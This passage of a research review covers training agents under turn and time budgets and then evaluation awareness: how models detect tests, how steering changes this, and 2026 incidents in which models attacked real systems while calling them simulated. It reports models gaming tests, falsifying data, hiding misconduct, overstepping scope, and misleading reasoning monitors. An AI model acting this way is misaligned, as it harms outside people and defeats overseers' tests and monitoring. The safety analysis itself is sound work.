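| InterCode-SQL (database queries) | 10 turns | 29.8 / 27.0 / 33.1% | 40.8 / 49.4 / 50.4% |

Across both models, all four tasks and three training algorithms, BudgetMix beat full-limit training by an average of 7.5 percentage points at a quarter of the limit, 5.3 at half and 4.0 at three quarters. It was ahead in all 24 comparisons at the tightest limit, which is unlikely to be chance. At the full limit it was still ahead by about 1.3 points on average, even though only one in ten of its training tasks had the full limit.

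BudgetMix also largely prevented the decline in the quality of single actions. During ordinary training on DeepCoder-MT, the success score rose by 0.331 while action quality fell by 0.097. With BudgetMix, success rose and action quality held steady or improved slightly. Rewarding every good move also worked on FrozenLake, where the exact value of a move is known. On BFCL, where that value is unknown, two methods that give the agent more detailed feedback did about as well as ordinary training.

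### The stated count or the varied limits

The agents trained at the full limit had the same counters in their prompts as the BudgetMix agents, so the gain comes from varying the limits. But Zhu and colleagues never removed the counters, so their results can't show whether varied limits would have helped without them.

The counters give an agent very little information when the limit never changes. With a fixed limit of ten, "three completed" always appears with "seven remaining", and the agent never sees a case where it has just started but has only two turns left. BudgetMix includes such cases, which could teach the agent to plan around the number of turns remaining. But short limits could also teach it to act more carefully from the start, whatever the counter shows. Giving an agent trained with BudgetMix a false count would help distinguish these possibilities, since an agent that uses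 the count should change its plan.

In the closest published test, *One Policy, Any Budget*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer questions with a limit of one to five searches. For the first fifth of training, the prompt showed the number of searches used and remaining on every turn and included an instruction to weigh them against what the model already knew. After that, the model received only the total at the start. The researchers compared this schedule with several others on one set of questions.

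| Count and advice in training | Count and advice in use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At first, then removed | No | Best |
| At first, then removed | Yes | No further gain |
| Throughout | No | Worse, especially with few searches |
| Never | No | Weakest of the trained versions |
| No training | Yes | Ineffective |

So the count and advice helped the model learn, but it could later do without them. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had internalized budgeting. This is an easy test of that claim, because a model can count up to five searches in its own transcript without help. It might still need a countdown if the limit were 70 turns. The experiment also can't separate the effects of the count and the advice, because the model received them together.

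Sun and colleagues gave their agent a bonus for answering correctly with searches left, which might encourage it to stop too soon. To check, they compared it with an agent trained without the bonus. On only 0.33% of the test questions, the agent trained with the bonus answered wrongly with searches left while the other agent answered correctly. The bonus also raised overall accuracy by 2.7 percentage points. Stopping too soon was probably rare because a wrong answer never earned the bonus.

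### Making the limit count

Training an agent with varied limits isn't enough to make it respect them if exceeding them carries no penalty. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, researchers at Apple and Oxford trained Qwen3.5 models on everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as music and payment apps, with varied limits on turns, tool calls or tokens. All the agents saw their remaining budget after every turn. One group, which was rewarded for solving the task even if it went over the limit, often went over.

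That group also made about one tool call per turn whatever its limit, although the prompt advised making several. Agents whose reward depended on the limit made about 1.9 calls per turn with a limit of 10 turns, and 1.5 to 1.6 with a limit of 32. This difference in behavior is better evidence than the BudgetMix results that training can teach an agent to respond to the stated limit.

The researchers also compared ten ways of making the turn limit matter. The table shows three of them and the average gap between each one and the method that solved the most tasks at each limit.

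| Rule in training | Reward for failing within the limit | Reward for going over | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the run at the limit | 0 | Can't happen | 7.6 points |
| Let the run continue | 0 | 0 | 3.3 points |
| Let the run continue, with a penalty | 0 | −1 | 6.0 points |

The penalty made agents the most likely to stay within their limits, but they solved fewer tasks, perhaps because it made them hesitant near the end. BudgetMix uses the least successful of the three rules, stopping runs at the limit, so it might improve if it let them continue for no reward. This is uncertain because the researchers trained most versions only once. When they repeated the training for another rule, its scores differed by about ten points at some limits.

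The skills carried over to limits the agents had not seen in training and, for turn limits, to a different set of assistant tasks. No method kept every run within its limit, so the harness still has to enforce any strict limit.

### When training removes pacing

Training can also remove a skill that the model already has. *Interoception*, a 2026 student report by Singh for a Stanford course, describes training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to solve arithmetic puzzles within 1 to 40 seconds. A simulated clock advanced by about 35 milliseconds for each token. After every 128 tokens, the prompt gave the time elapsed and remaining.

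| Training | Puzzles solved | Correlation between time limit and answering time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 0.79 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 55% | −0.01 |
| Small bonus for timing (0.15) | 50% | −0.06 |
| Larger bonus for timing (0.30) | 17% | 0.90 |

The untrained model took longer when it had more time, but the model rewarded only for correct answers did not. It ran to about four times its limit on average and left 42% of the puzzles unanswered. The two models apparently had different prompts, which could explain part of the change. But Singh also took a model that paced well and trained it further for correct answers alone, and its correlation fell from 0.90 to −0.02.

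None of Singh's reward designs produced a model that both paced well and solved many puzzles. Singh attributes this to the incentive to be correct, since more time can only help on a search problem. A more specific reason may be that, in every design with results, a late correct answer earned more than an on-time wrong one, and the harness never cut a run off at its time limit. Singh didn't try giving late answers no reward, which worked well in the Apple and Oxford experiments.

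The untrained model's pacing is also less impressive than the correlation suggests. Its prompt told it to answer when time was nearly out, so it may mostly have followed that instruction, and the answers it gave then were usually wrong. An agent that always took twice its allowed time would have a perfect correlation. The report tested one model on one kind of puzzle, with one training run per setting, so it is a useful warning about rewards but weak evidence about agents in general. *Timely Machine* (2026), which trains agents against real elapsed time, reports that specialized training can significantly improve their ability to plan around it.

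### Better behavior or a better count

None of these studies reports whether training made the models' statements about their remaining turns, tokens or time more accurate. Their rewards don't depend on such statements, so a BudgetMix agent that has three turns left but writes that it has nine still gets the full reward if it solves the task. Training could indirectly make the statements more accurate if the agent uses the number in its written reasoning and wrong numbers lead to failed runs. But the correct number is in the prompt, so the agent only has to copy it and gets no practice in keeping count.

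Sun and colleagues' later training does require the model to keep track for itself, but they measured its answers and searches, not the counts it stated. In the Apple and Oxford experiments, agents with a token limit had to begin each turn by stating how many tokens the turn would use. Those forecasts could have shown whether training improves estimates of how many tokens an action will use, but the paper doesn't report their accuracy. When Lin and colleagues rewarded a model directly for estimating the tokens it still needed, its estimates improved.

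Researchers could settle the question with existing models by comparing one trained at the full limit with one trained with BudgetMix. They would state the limit once, remove the counters, and ask each model partway through recorded runs how many turns it has left. If both make the same errors but the BudgetMix model still does better under tight limits, training has improved its behavior but not its count of the turns left.

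A model that has learned to plan by a turn counter may also perform worse when the counter is wrong, while a model that ignores the counter is unaffected.

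## Whether models know they are being tested, and what turn limits reveal

An agent could take a turn counter as a sign that it is being tested, because people who test agents usually limit their turns, and it could behave differently as a result. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is in a test rather than doing real work.

An agent can know that it is being tested, what its limit is, or that it is a model running in a harness. These are easy to confuse, but an agent can know any one of them without the others. In *R³-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents divide a limited number of actions among several problems, the harness shows the agent how many actions it has used and how many remain. The agent can copy those numbers without considering whether the work is a test. Developers also put limits on real work. *ASPIRE* (2026), a research tool whose agent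 looks for formulas that describe measured data, ends a round by default after 60 turns, 3,600 seconds or 10 dollars.

An agent repairing a real program in Claude Code may know that it is a model calling tools but not know the size of its context window. A model can also correctly suspect a test while misdescribing its own harness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a contrived scenario in which the model worked with tools and no human user. One of its reasons for suspecting a test was that the setup treated it as an autonomous agent, which is fairly common in real use. It wrote, "I don't operate as an autonomous agent in a development environment." The same model misjudged its remaining tokens in Cognition's agent.

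A model can also know that it is being tested but be wrong about what the test measures or which of the systems it can reach are part of the test, and this mistake has had the most serious consequences so far.

### Asking models, reading their reasoning and changing their internals

The simplest measurement is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. *Do models know when they are being evaluated?*, a report from early 2025, tried 162 wordings of the question. Its three authors rated how realistic 198 samples seemed and compared the models' answers with those ratings. The correlation was about 0.6 on chats and 0.8 on agent transcripts for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The raters often disagreed with each other, so these correlations measure agreement with human impressions rather than accuracy.

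The project grew into Needham and colleagues' benchmark, the first large one, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Its main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen transcript of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best model reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent transcripts.

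Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) updated this method in *EvalDetectBench* with 746 newer transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They assembled 20 questions, four of them from Needham and colleagues' benchmark, and chose the best set of up to five for each model, because a set that works well for one model can work badly for another. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Each company's newest closed model outscored its older ones.

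Besides affecting the score, the wording of a question can change what the model is being asked. On two sets of work-like tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never called the transcripts tests when Li and colleagues asked about the motivation behind them, but it did so more than 89% of the time when they asked about the origin. Both answers could be reasonable, because a benchmark built from real software problems comes from a test but contains a practical request. A single question therefore can't establish how the model interprets its situation.

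Asking a model whether it is being tested also shows only whether it can recognize a test when someone raises the subject. To find out whether it thinks of this unprompted, researchers read its reasoning and messages. In test scenarios run by Anthropic's automated auditor, which is itself a model, Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test, or refused to continue for that reason, in about 13% of transcripts. Anthropic also published the findings of two outside groups that tested an early version of the model.

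| Tester | Sonnet 4.5 | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body | 16.6% | 3.5% (Sonnet 4), 1.6% (Opus 4.1) |
| Apollo Research, a nonprofit | 58% | 22% (Opus 4.1) |

Each percentage is the share of runs in which the model mentioned a test without prompting. The two groups used different scenarios, so only comparisons within a row mean much. When AISI asked the models directly whether they were being tested, Sonnet 4.5 did no better than its predecessors, so it had apparently become more likely to mention tests without getting better at recognizing them.

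Remarks about being tested are hard to count. In *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a keyword search of 1,680 runs returned mostly ordinary task language, such as a "simulated" service or a "supervisor" program. *Propensity Inference* (2026) instead used GPT-5 as a classifier and told it to include any suspicion that the environment was hypothetical or not genuine. That criterion is broader than suspecting a test, and it arguably covers an agent that says, usually correctly, that its database contains sample data.

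A model might also recognize a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for an internal signal of this recognition in six open models. They gave each model 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and averaged the difference in internal activity. At each model's best layer, this difference separated real chats from test prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of the models' answers contained no sign of awareness, and the correlation between the internal signal and stated awareness never exceeded 0.19.

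The low correlation between the evaluation signal and mentions of testing is weaker evidence of a disconnect than it appears. If a fraction *p* of answers mentions a test, the rank correlation can't exceed √(3*p*(1 − *p*)), even when every answer that mentions a test has a stronger signal than every answer that doesn't. With *p* at 5%, that limit is about 0.38. The signal may also partly reflect writing style, since real chats and benchmark questions read differently. But when the researchers strengthened the signal inside four of the models, those models generally mentioned tests more often, so the signal has some connection to what they write.

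By 2026, evaluation awareness had become a standard caveat in companies' own reports. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models, and that awareness in Mythos 5 was significant and "not always verbalized". OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra. Willison (2025) noted that Anthropic withheld full results from one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often recognized them as tests. Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment for the same reason.

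### How often models take real use for a test

A model that called everything a test would identify every test correctly, so how often it mistakes real use for a test matters as much as how often it recognizes tests. That error rate varies greatly with the method.

| Real use | Measurement | Share labeled a test or simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4 answered one question three times per prompt | At most 6%, and those six may have been tests |
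| Published sessions with coding agents | Six models answered two questions per session | About 50% |
| OpenAI's internal traffic | Unprompted statements about being in a simulation | 0.76% |

The first row comes from a reader's comment on *Do models know when they are being evaluated?*. The same reader also worded the question as an auditor's request to find synthetic conversations, and got far more false alarms.

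The 50% comes from an experiment in which Li and colleagues had six models judge real sessions produced by each of the six. The judges labeled real sessions as tests 41% of the time when Claude Opus 4.5 had produced them, 53% for GPT models and 60% for Gemini models. Models showed little bias toward transcripts from their own family.

AUROC doesn't show these errors because it depends only on how the transcripts rank. A model can rank tests above real use fairly reliably and still call half of the real sessions tests. The best models in the benchmark gave a subset of its tests an average "test" score above 0.83. Suppose a model labels 83% of tests and 50% of real sessions as tests, and one session in a hundred is a test. Out of 10,000 sessions, it will correctly label 83 tests and wrongly label 4,950 real sessions, so fewer than 2% of the sessions it calls tests will be tests.

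Asking a model whether it is being tested gives it reason to suspect that it is, so these figures probably overstate how often it mistakes real work for a test when nobody asks. OpenAI's 0.76% is closer to that unprompted rate, though it covers only what the model wrote down. It also shows that a model's claim to be in a simulation is poor evidence that it is in one.

### Whether a turn limit gives a test away

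No published study appears to have varied a turn limit or a countdown and measured whether models became more likely to suspect a test, so it's unclear whether models treat limits as a cue. Limits are also missing from the lists of cues that researchers have compiled. *Do models know when they are being evaluated?* identified multiple-choice options, harmful requests, folders with names such as "testbed" and a tool for submitting answers as signs of a test, while typing errors and changes of plan made a conversation seem more real. Limits don't appear in any of Li and colleagues' 20 questions either.

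How much a limit should count as evidence depends on how common limits are in each setting. By Bayes' rule, seeing one multiplies the odds of a test by

P(limit | test) / P(limit | real use).

If, for illustration, 60% of tests and 20% of real sessions state a turn limit, seeing one triples the odds that a session is a test. An agent that had considered a test and real use equally likely should raise its estimate of the chance of a test to 75%, and one that had started at 1% should raise it to about 3%. Turn limits are probably becoming weaker evidence of a test, because companies now sell countdowns as a feature for ordinary work.

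The kind of limit may matter more than its existence. A budget of ten dollars suggests that somebody is paying for the result. Fifteen guesses at a secret number suggests a puzzle, and Google DeepMind used exactly that task in a study of its Gemini models. The number lies between 1 and 1,024, and after each wrong guess the model learns whether to go higher or lower, but 30% of these answers are false. Each answer therefore carries at most

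1 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.7 log₂ 0.7 ≈ 0.12 bits

of information. Fifteen of them give less than 2 bits, whereas picking out one number from 1,024 takes 10. Barring a lucky guess, an honest player will usually fail. The number is stored in a file that the model can open, and Gemini often looked, even when the prompt told it that it could give up.

An agent would need about 84 guesses to get the missing information. But raising the limit to 84 would also make honest play worthwhile, so a drop in cheating wouldn't show whether the lower limit had made the task look like a test. To test whether limits act as a cue, an experiment has to change what the agent is told while keeping the task equally difficult.

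A suitable experiment could borrow a distinction from *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which separates the realism of the task from the realism of the environment and compares tests with AISI's own use of Claude Code. Researchers would collect transcripts of real work and of tests, cut each one at the same turn, and make four versions of it. They would leave one version unchanged and add a single line to each of the others: an irrelevant line of similar length, a total turn limit, or a countdown. They would then ask several models, in several wordings, whether each version came from a test. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%, they would need nearly 400 transcripts per version, or fewer if they compared versions of the same transcript.

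If the limit and the countdown made models suspect a test more than the irrelevant line did, limits would be a cue that models use to detect tests. The researchers should also look at the real transcripts separately, because if limits make models wrongly suspect a test during ordinary work, that would be a reason not to show countdowns there.

Experiments must vary the displayed number independently of the number of turns the agent has taken, because a long run can by itself change a model's answers. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the continuation of a run in which Claude Mythos 5 had targeted a real person's software project during an AISI security test. After every turn, they asked the model whether the project's maintainer was real. The longer it continued, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated.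 Another model checked what Mythos 5 had observed in the 25 replays, and found evidence that the maintainer was part of the exercise in only one replay and evidence against it in 18.

If there had been a countdown, it would also have been falling during those turns, and a careless investigator could have attributed the change to it. Replaying the same turn with different numbers on the counter would avoid this mistake.

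Even a clear result wouldn't show that suspicion changes what agents do with their turns. To find out, the researchers would have to let the agents continue and compare their behavior. They could also suppress the model's internal signal that it is being tested in half the runs. If the countdown affected behavior equally with and without that signal, the agents would probably be responding to the number itself.

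### Better behavior in some tests, worse in others

The usual worry is that a model behaves well because it has detected that it is being tested. Anthropic examined this in Sonnet 4.5 using steering, a technique its researchers later used on the "desperate" vector. They identified internal patterns associated with tests and fiction, then weakened those patterns while the model was in situations that encouraged misbehavior.

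| Test | Mentioned a test before steering | Misbehaved before | Highest rate after | Sonnet 4, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 8 to 9% | About 11% |
| 50 research tasks open to sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

Weakening ten random patterns by the same amount produced no misbehavior, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. In one scenario, the model deleted files to cover up its own misconduct only after the researchers had weakened a test-related pattern. Its original answer had never mentioned a test, which suggests that awareness of a test can affect a model's behavior even when the model doesn't say so.

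Recognizing tests therefore explains some of Sonnet 4.5's good results, but probably not most of them, because the steered model still behaved far better than Sonnet 4 on the sabotage tasks. The steering may not have removed all of the model's awareness of being tested, so the numbers in the table could understate its effect.

Suspecting a test can also make behavior worse. Google DeepMind studied Gemini in the secret-number task, in 40 work scenarios where getting results conflicts with ethics, and in a story in which an AI can blackmail an employee to avoid being wiped. In runs where Gemini clearly reasoned that the scenario was contrived, it behaved unethically almost as often as it did overall. Its behavior depended on what it took the scenario to be.

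| What Gemini took the scenario for | Unethical actions compared with its overall rate |
|---|---|
| A trap or an attempt to trick it into a violation | Almost none |
| A test of its ethics or safety | Fewer |
| A puzzle or a test of skill | More |
| A simulation or role-play | More |

Gemini's reasoning was sometimes confused. In one run, its reasoning identified "a classic AI ethics test" and considered whether there was an ethical trap. Gemini then falsified data, while its reasoning described "an incredibly clever puzzle".

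Google DeepMind points out that these are correlations. Gemini might cheat because it sees a puzzle, or scenarios that invite cheating might also look more like puzzles. The model could also choose an action first and then find a description that excuses it, though the researchers doubt this because a model that blackmails someone fails the test whatever its reasoning. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), which reproduces a security incident involving OpenAI's agents, describes a similar run in which GLM 5.2, an open model, concluded that it was in a constructed test of capability and then tried creative methods outside its permitted scope.

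Other studies find little effect in either direction. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention a test, while Nayan and colleagues found that recognizing a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it vary independently. These findings fit the rest of the evidence reasonably well, because averaging runs in which a model saw the test as a trap with runs in which it saw a puzzle could hide two opposite effects.

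This makes it hard to correct test results to estimate how models behave in real use. If models always behaved better when they knew they were being tested, the amount of misconduct in a test would be a minimum for real use. Gemini's results show that we can't assume this. Its misconduct in tests still counts against it, though, because real work can also look like a puzzle.

### When models treated real systems as simulated

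In 2026, several models acted against real outside systems during security tests and stated in their reasoning that the systems were part of a simulation. Anthropic assessed four such incidents that September. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. The models correctly believed they were in a test but wrongly treated everything they could reach as part of it. A benchmark that only measures whether models recognize a test would have scored them as correct.

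In July, Anthropic described the events as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were simulated. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in its September assessment. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased toward conclusions that let them continue, and it regrets using what Claude wrote to make strong claims about what Claude believed.

The company's experiments with Mythos 5, the most worrying case, support the change. When its researchers showed fresh copies of the model one tool result at a time, without the preceding work, the copies were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. They also replayed the run from chosen points, editing the evidence to make a simulation less plausible. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In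 the original run, it had sometimes noted that its next step would work whether or not its surroundings were real.

If the model had sincerely believed it was in a simulation, it should have behaved differently as that belief became harder to hold. The replays therefore suggest that its statements had little influence on its actions, though they don't show that it was lying.

In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognized its target as a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack. It became much less likely to proceed when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorized the attack. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether its internet access was real and decided that it was inside a complete replica of the internet. It eventually realized its mistake and stopped, but in most replays it carried on.

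AISI's investigation of its own incident with Mythos 5 reached similar conclusions. Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 clarifications to the summary from which the model resumed its work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 still continued in every replay, even though it usually answered correctly when asked whether this would harm a real person and was out of scope. Five other models showed a smaller gap between their answers and their actions, which can also occur with the number of turns left.

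The model often gave bad reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. For example, it treated an instruction file for an AI coding assistant as a sign of a staged project, although many human programmers keep one. It also cited the date being 2026. All the invalid reasons the researchers catalogued supported the conclusion that let the model continue.

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises to see how many would act against outsiders. Mythos 5 fully carried out such actions in 60% of runs, and the newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%. Better training, better recognition of the test, or both may have caused the drop. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that the exercise might be a test of its alignment, and the later Anthropic models did so much more often. When the researchers asked afterward what the exercise was for, Mythos 5 identified it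 as an alignment test in 45% of cases, so it could often recognize a test that it had not considered while working.

GPT-6 Astra carried the behavior through to the end in 32% of runs, but in 89% of them it also correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. The researchers can't be sure that it would act this way on the real internet. They still recommend treating this behavior as important evidence of a problem, because models have made the same statement about real systems. Anthropic's replication had the same difficulty. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of its simulated runs, but only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The rate for Mythos 5 was 80%.

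An agent's false belief that it is in a simulation can also mislead monitoring programs. Some of Anthropic's new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raises the company's estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty created by the incidents.

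A test that finds no misconduct would not prove that a model behaves well. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned substantially about the test environment. It warned that a sharp fall in bad behavior in future models could be a reason for more concern, because the models might have learned to avoid detection.

### Tests that end before the behavior appears

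Limits also affect what a test can find, whether or not the agent knows about them. In AISI's 100 exercises, Claude Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length that it filled its one-million-token context window before reaching the turn limit in 153 of 200 runs. The researchers had not enabled compaction, so the context window acted as a second limit on interaction, and a tighter one for this model. The context window stopped only 6 of 500 runs with Opus 5, 2 of 300 with Mythos 5.1, and none with the other models.

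Opus 4.8 reached the final stage in 8% of its runs, or about 16. Järviniemi and colleagues think the rate could have been higher in longer tests. They point out that 27% of its runs reached the earlier stage of creating a false identity but only 6% went on to influence a human reviewer, while the other models' rates for these two stages were closer together.

The results are consistent with a rate anywhere from 8% to about 85%. The rate stays at 8% if none of the interrupted runs would have gone further. It rises to 169 out of 200 if all 16 were among the 47 runs that did not fill the window and every interrupted run would have ended the same way as those 16. Neither extreme is likely, but the data alone can't establish that Opus 4.8 is safer in this respect than Mythos 5.

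Medical researchers face the same problem when patients leave a trial early, and their usual solution would help here. It estimates the risk in each period only from those who are still taking part. Suppose that 100 agents start a test and four misbehave in the first half. The context limit then stops 60, and nine of the remaining 36 misbehave in the second half. A simple count gives 13%. The corrected estimate is

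1 − (1 − 4/100) × (1 − 9/36) = 28%.

The correction assumes that the interrupted agents would have behaved like those that continued. This is doubtful for Opus 4.8. The runs that fill its context window contain the most reasoning, and an agent may reason at length because it is stuck or deciding whether to continue. Rerunning the test with compaction would be better.

Turn limits tend to cut off runs on harder tasks. In *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark on judging scientific ideas, the runs that used up their message budget were concentrated in the hardest tasks, where agents kept searching and checking without reaching an answer. Leaving these runs out would make the agents look better than they are, while counting them as ordinary failures would hide that some might have succeeded with more turns.

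Some harnesses preserve the work an agent has finished when it reaches a limit. In *ASPIRE*, the harness evaluates every candidate formula the agent has delivered. *R³-Bench* blocks further counted actions but still lets the agent finalize its answer. Neither method can show what the agent would have done next, which is the information needed to test for misconduct.

The same limit can also give models different numbers of turns. AISI's limit counted the turns of the model that simulated the environment, and the tested models usually took fewer. Among runs that used the full budget of 200, the median was 196 turns for Mythos 5 and 146 for GPT-6 Astra. Mythos 5's extra turns could explain some of the gap between their rates of 60% and 32%.

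The length of a run also changes the measured rate of evaluation awareness. If a model has a constant chance *q* of mentioning a test on each turn, the share of runs with at least one mention after *k* turns is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ. If *q* is 0.5%, that share is 22% after 50 turns and 63% after 200. The same model could therefore seem about three times as aware in the longer test. Testers could avoid this by reporting mentions per turn, or by comparing runs at the same turn.

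Long tests matter most for the behavior in Anthropic's incidents, where each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. A test that starts fresh and stops after a few dozen turns would end before an agent had tried all the permitted approaches and started looking for others. AISI partly avoided this problem by starting its exercises with a summary of earlier failed attempts, which put the models in a position they might have reached after a long run.
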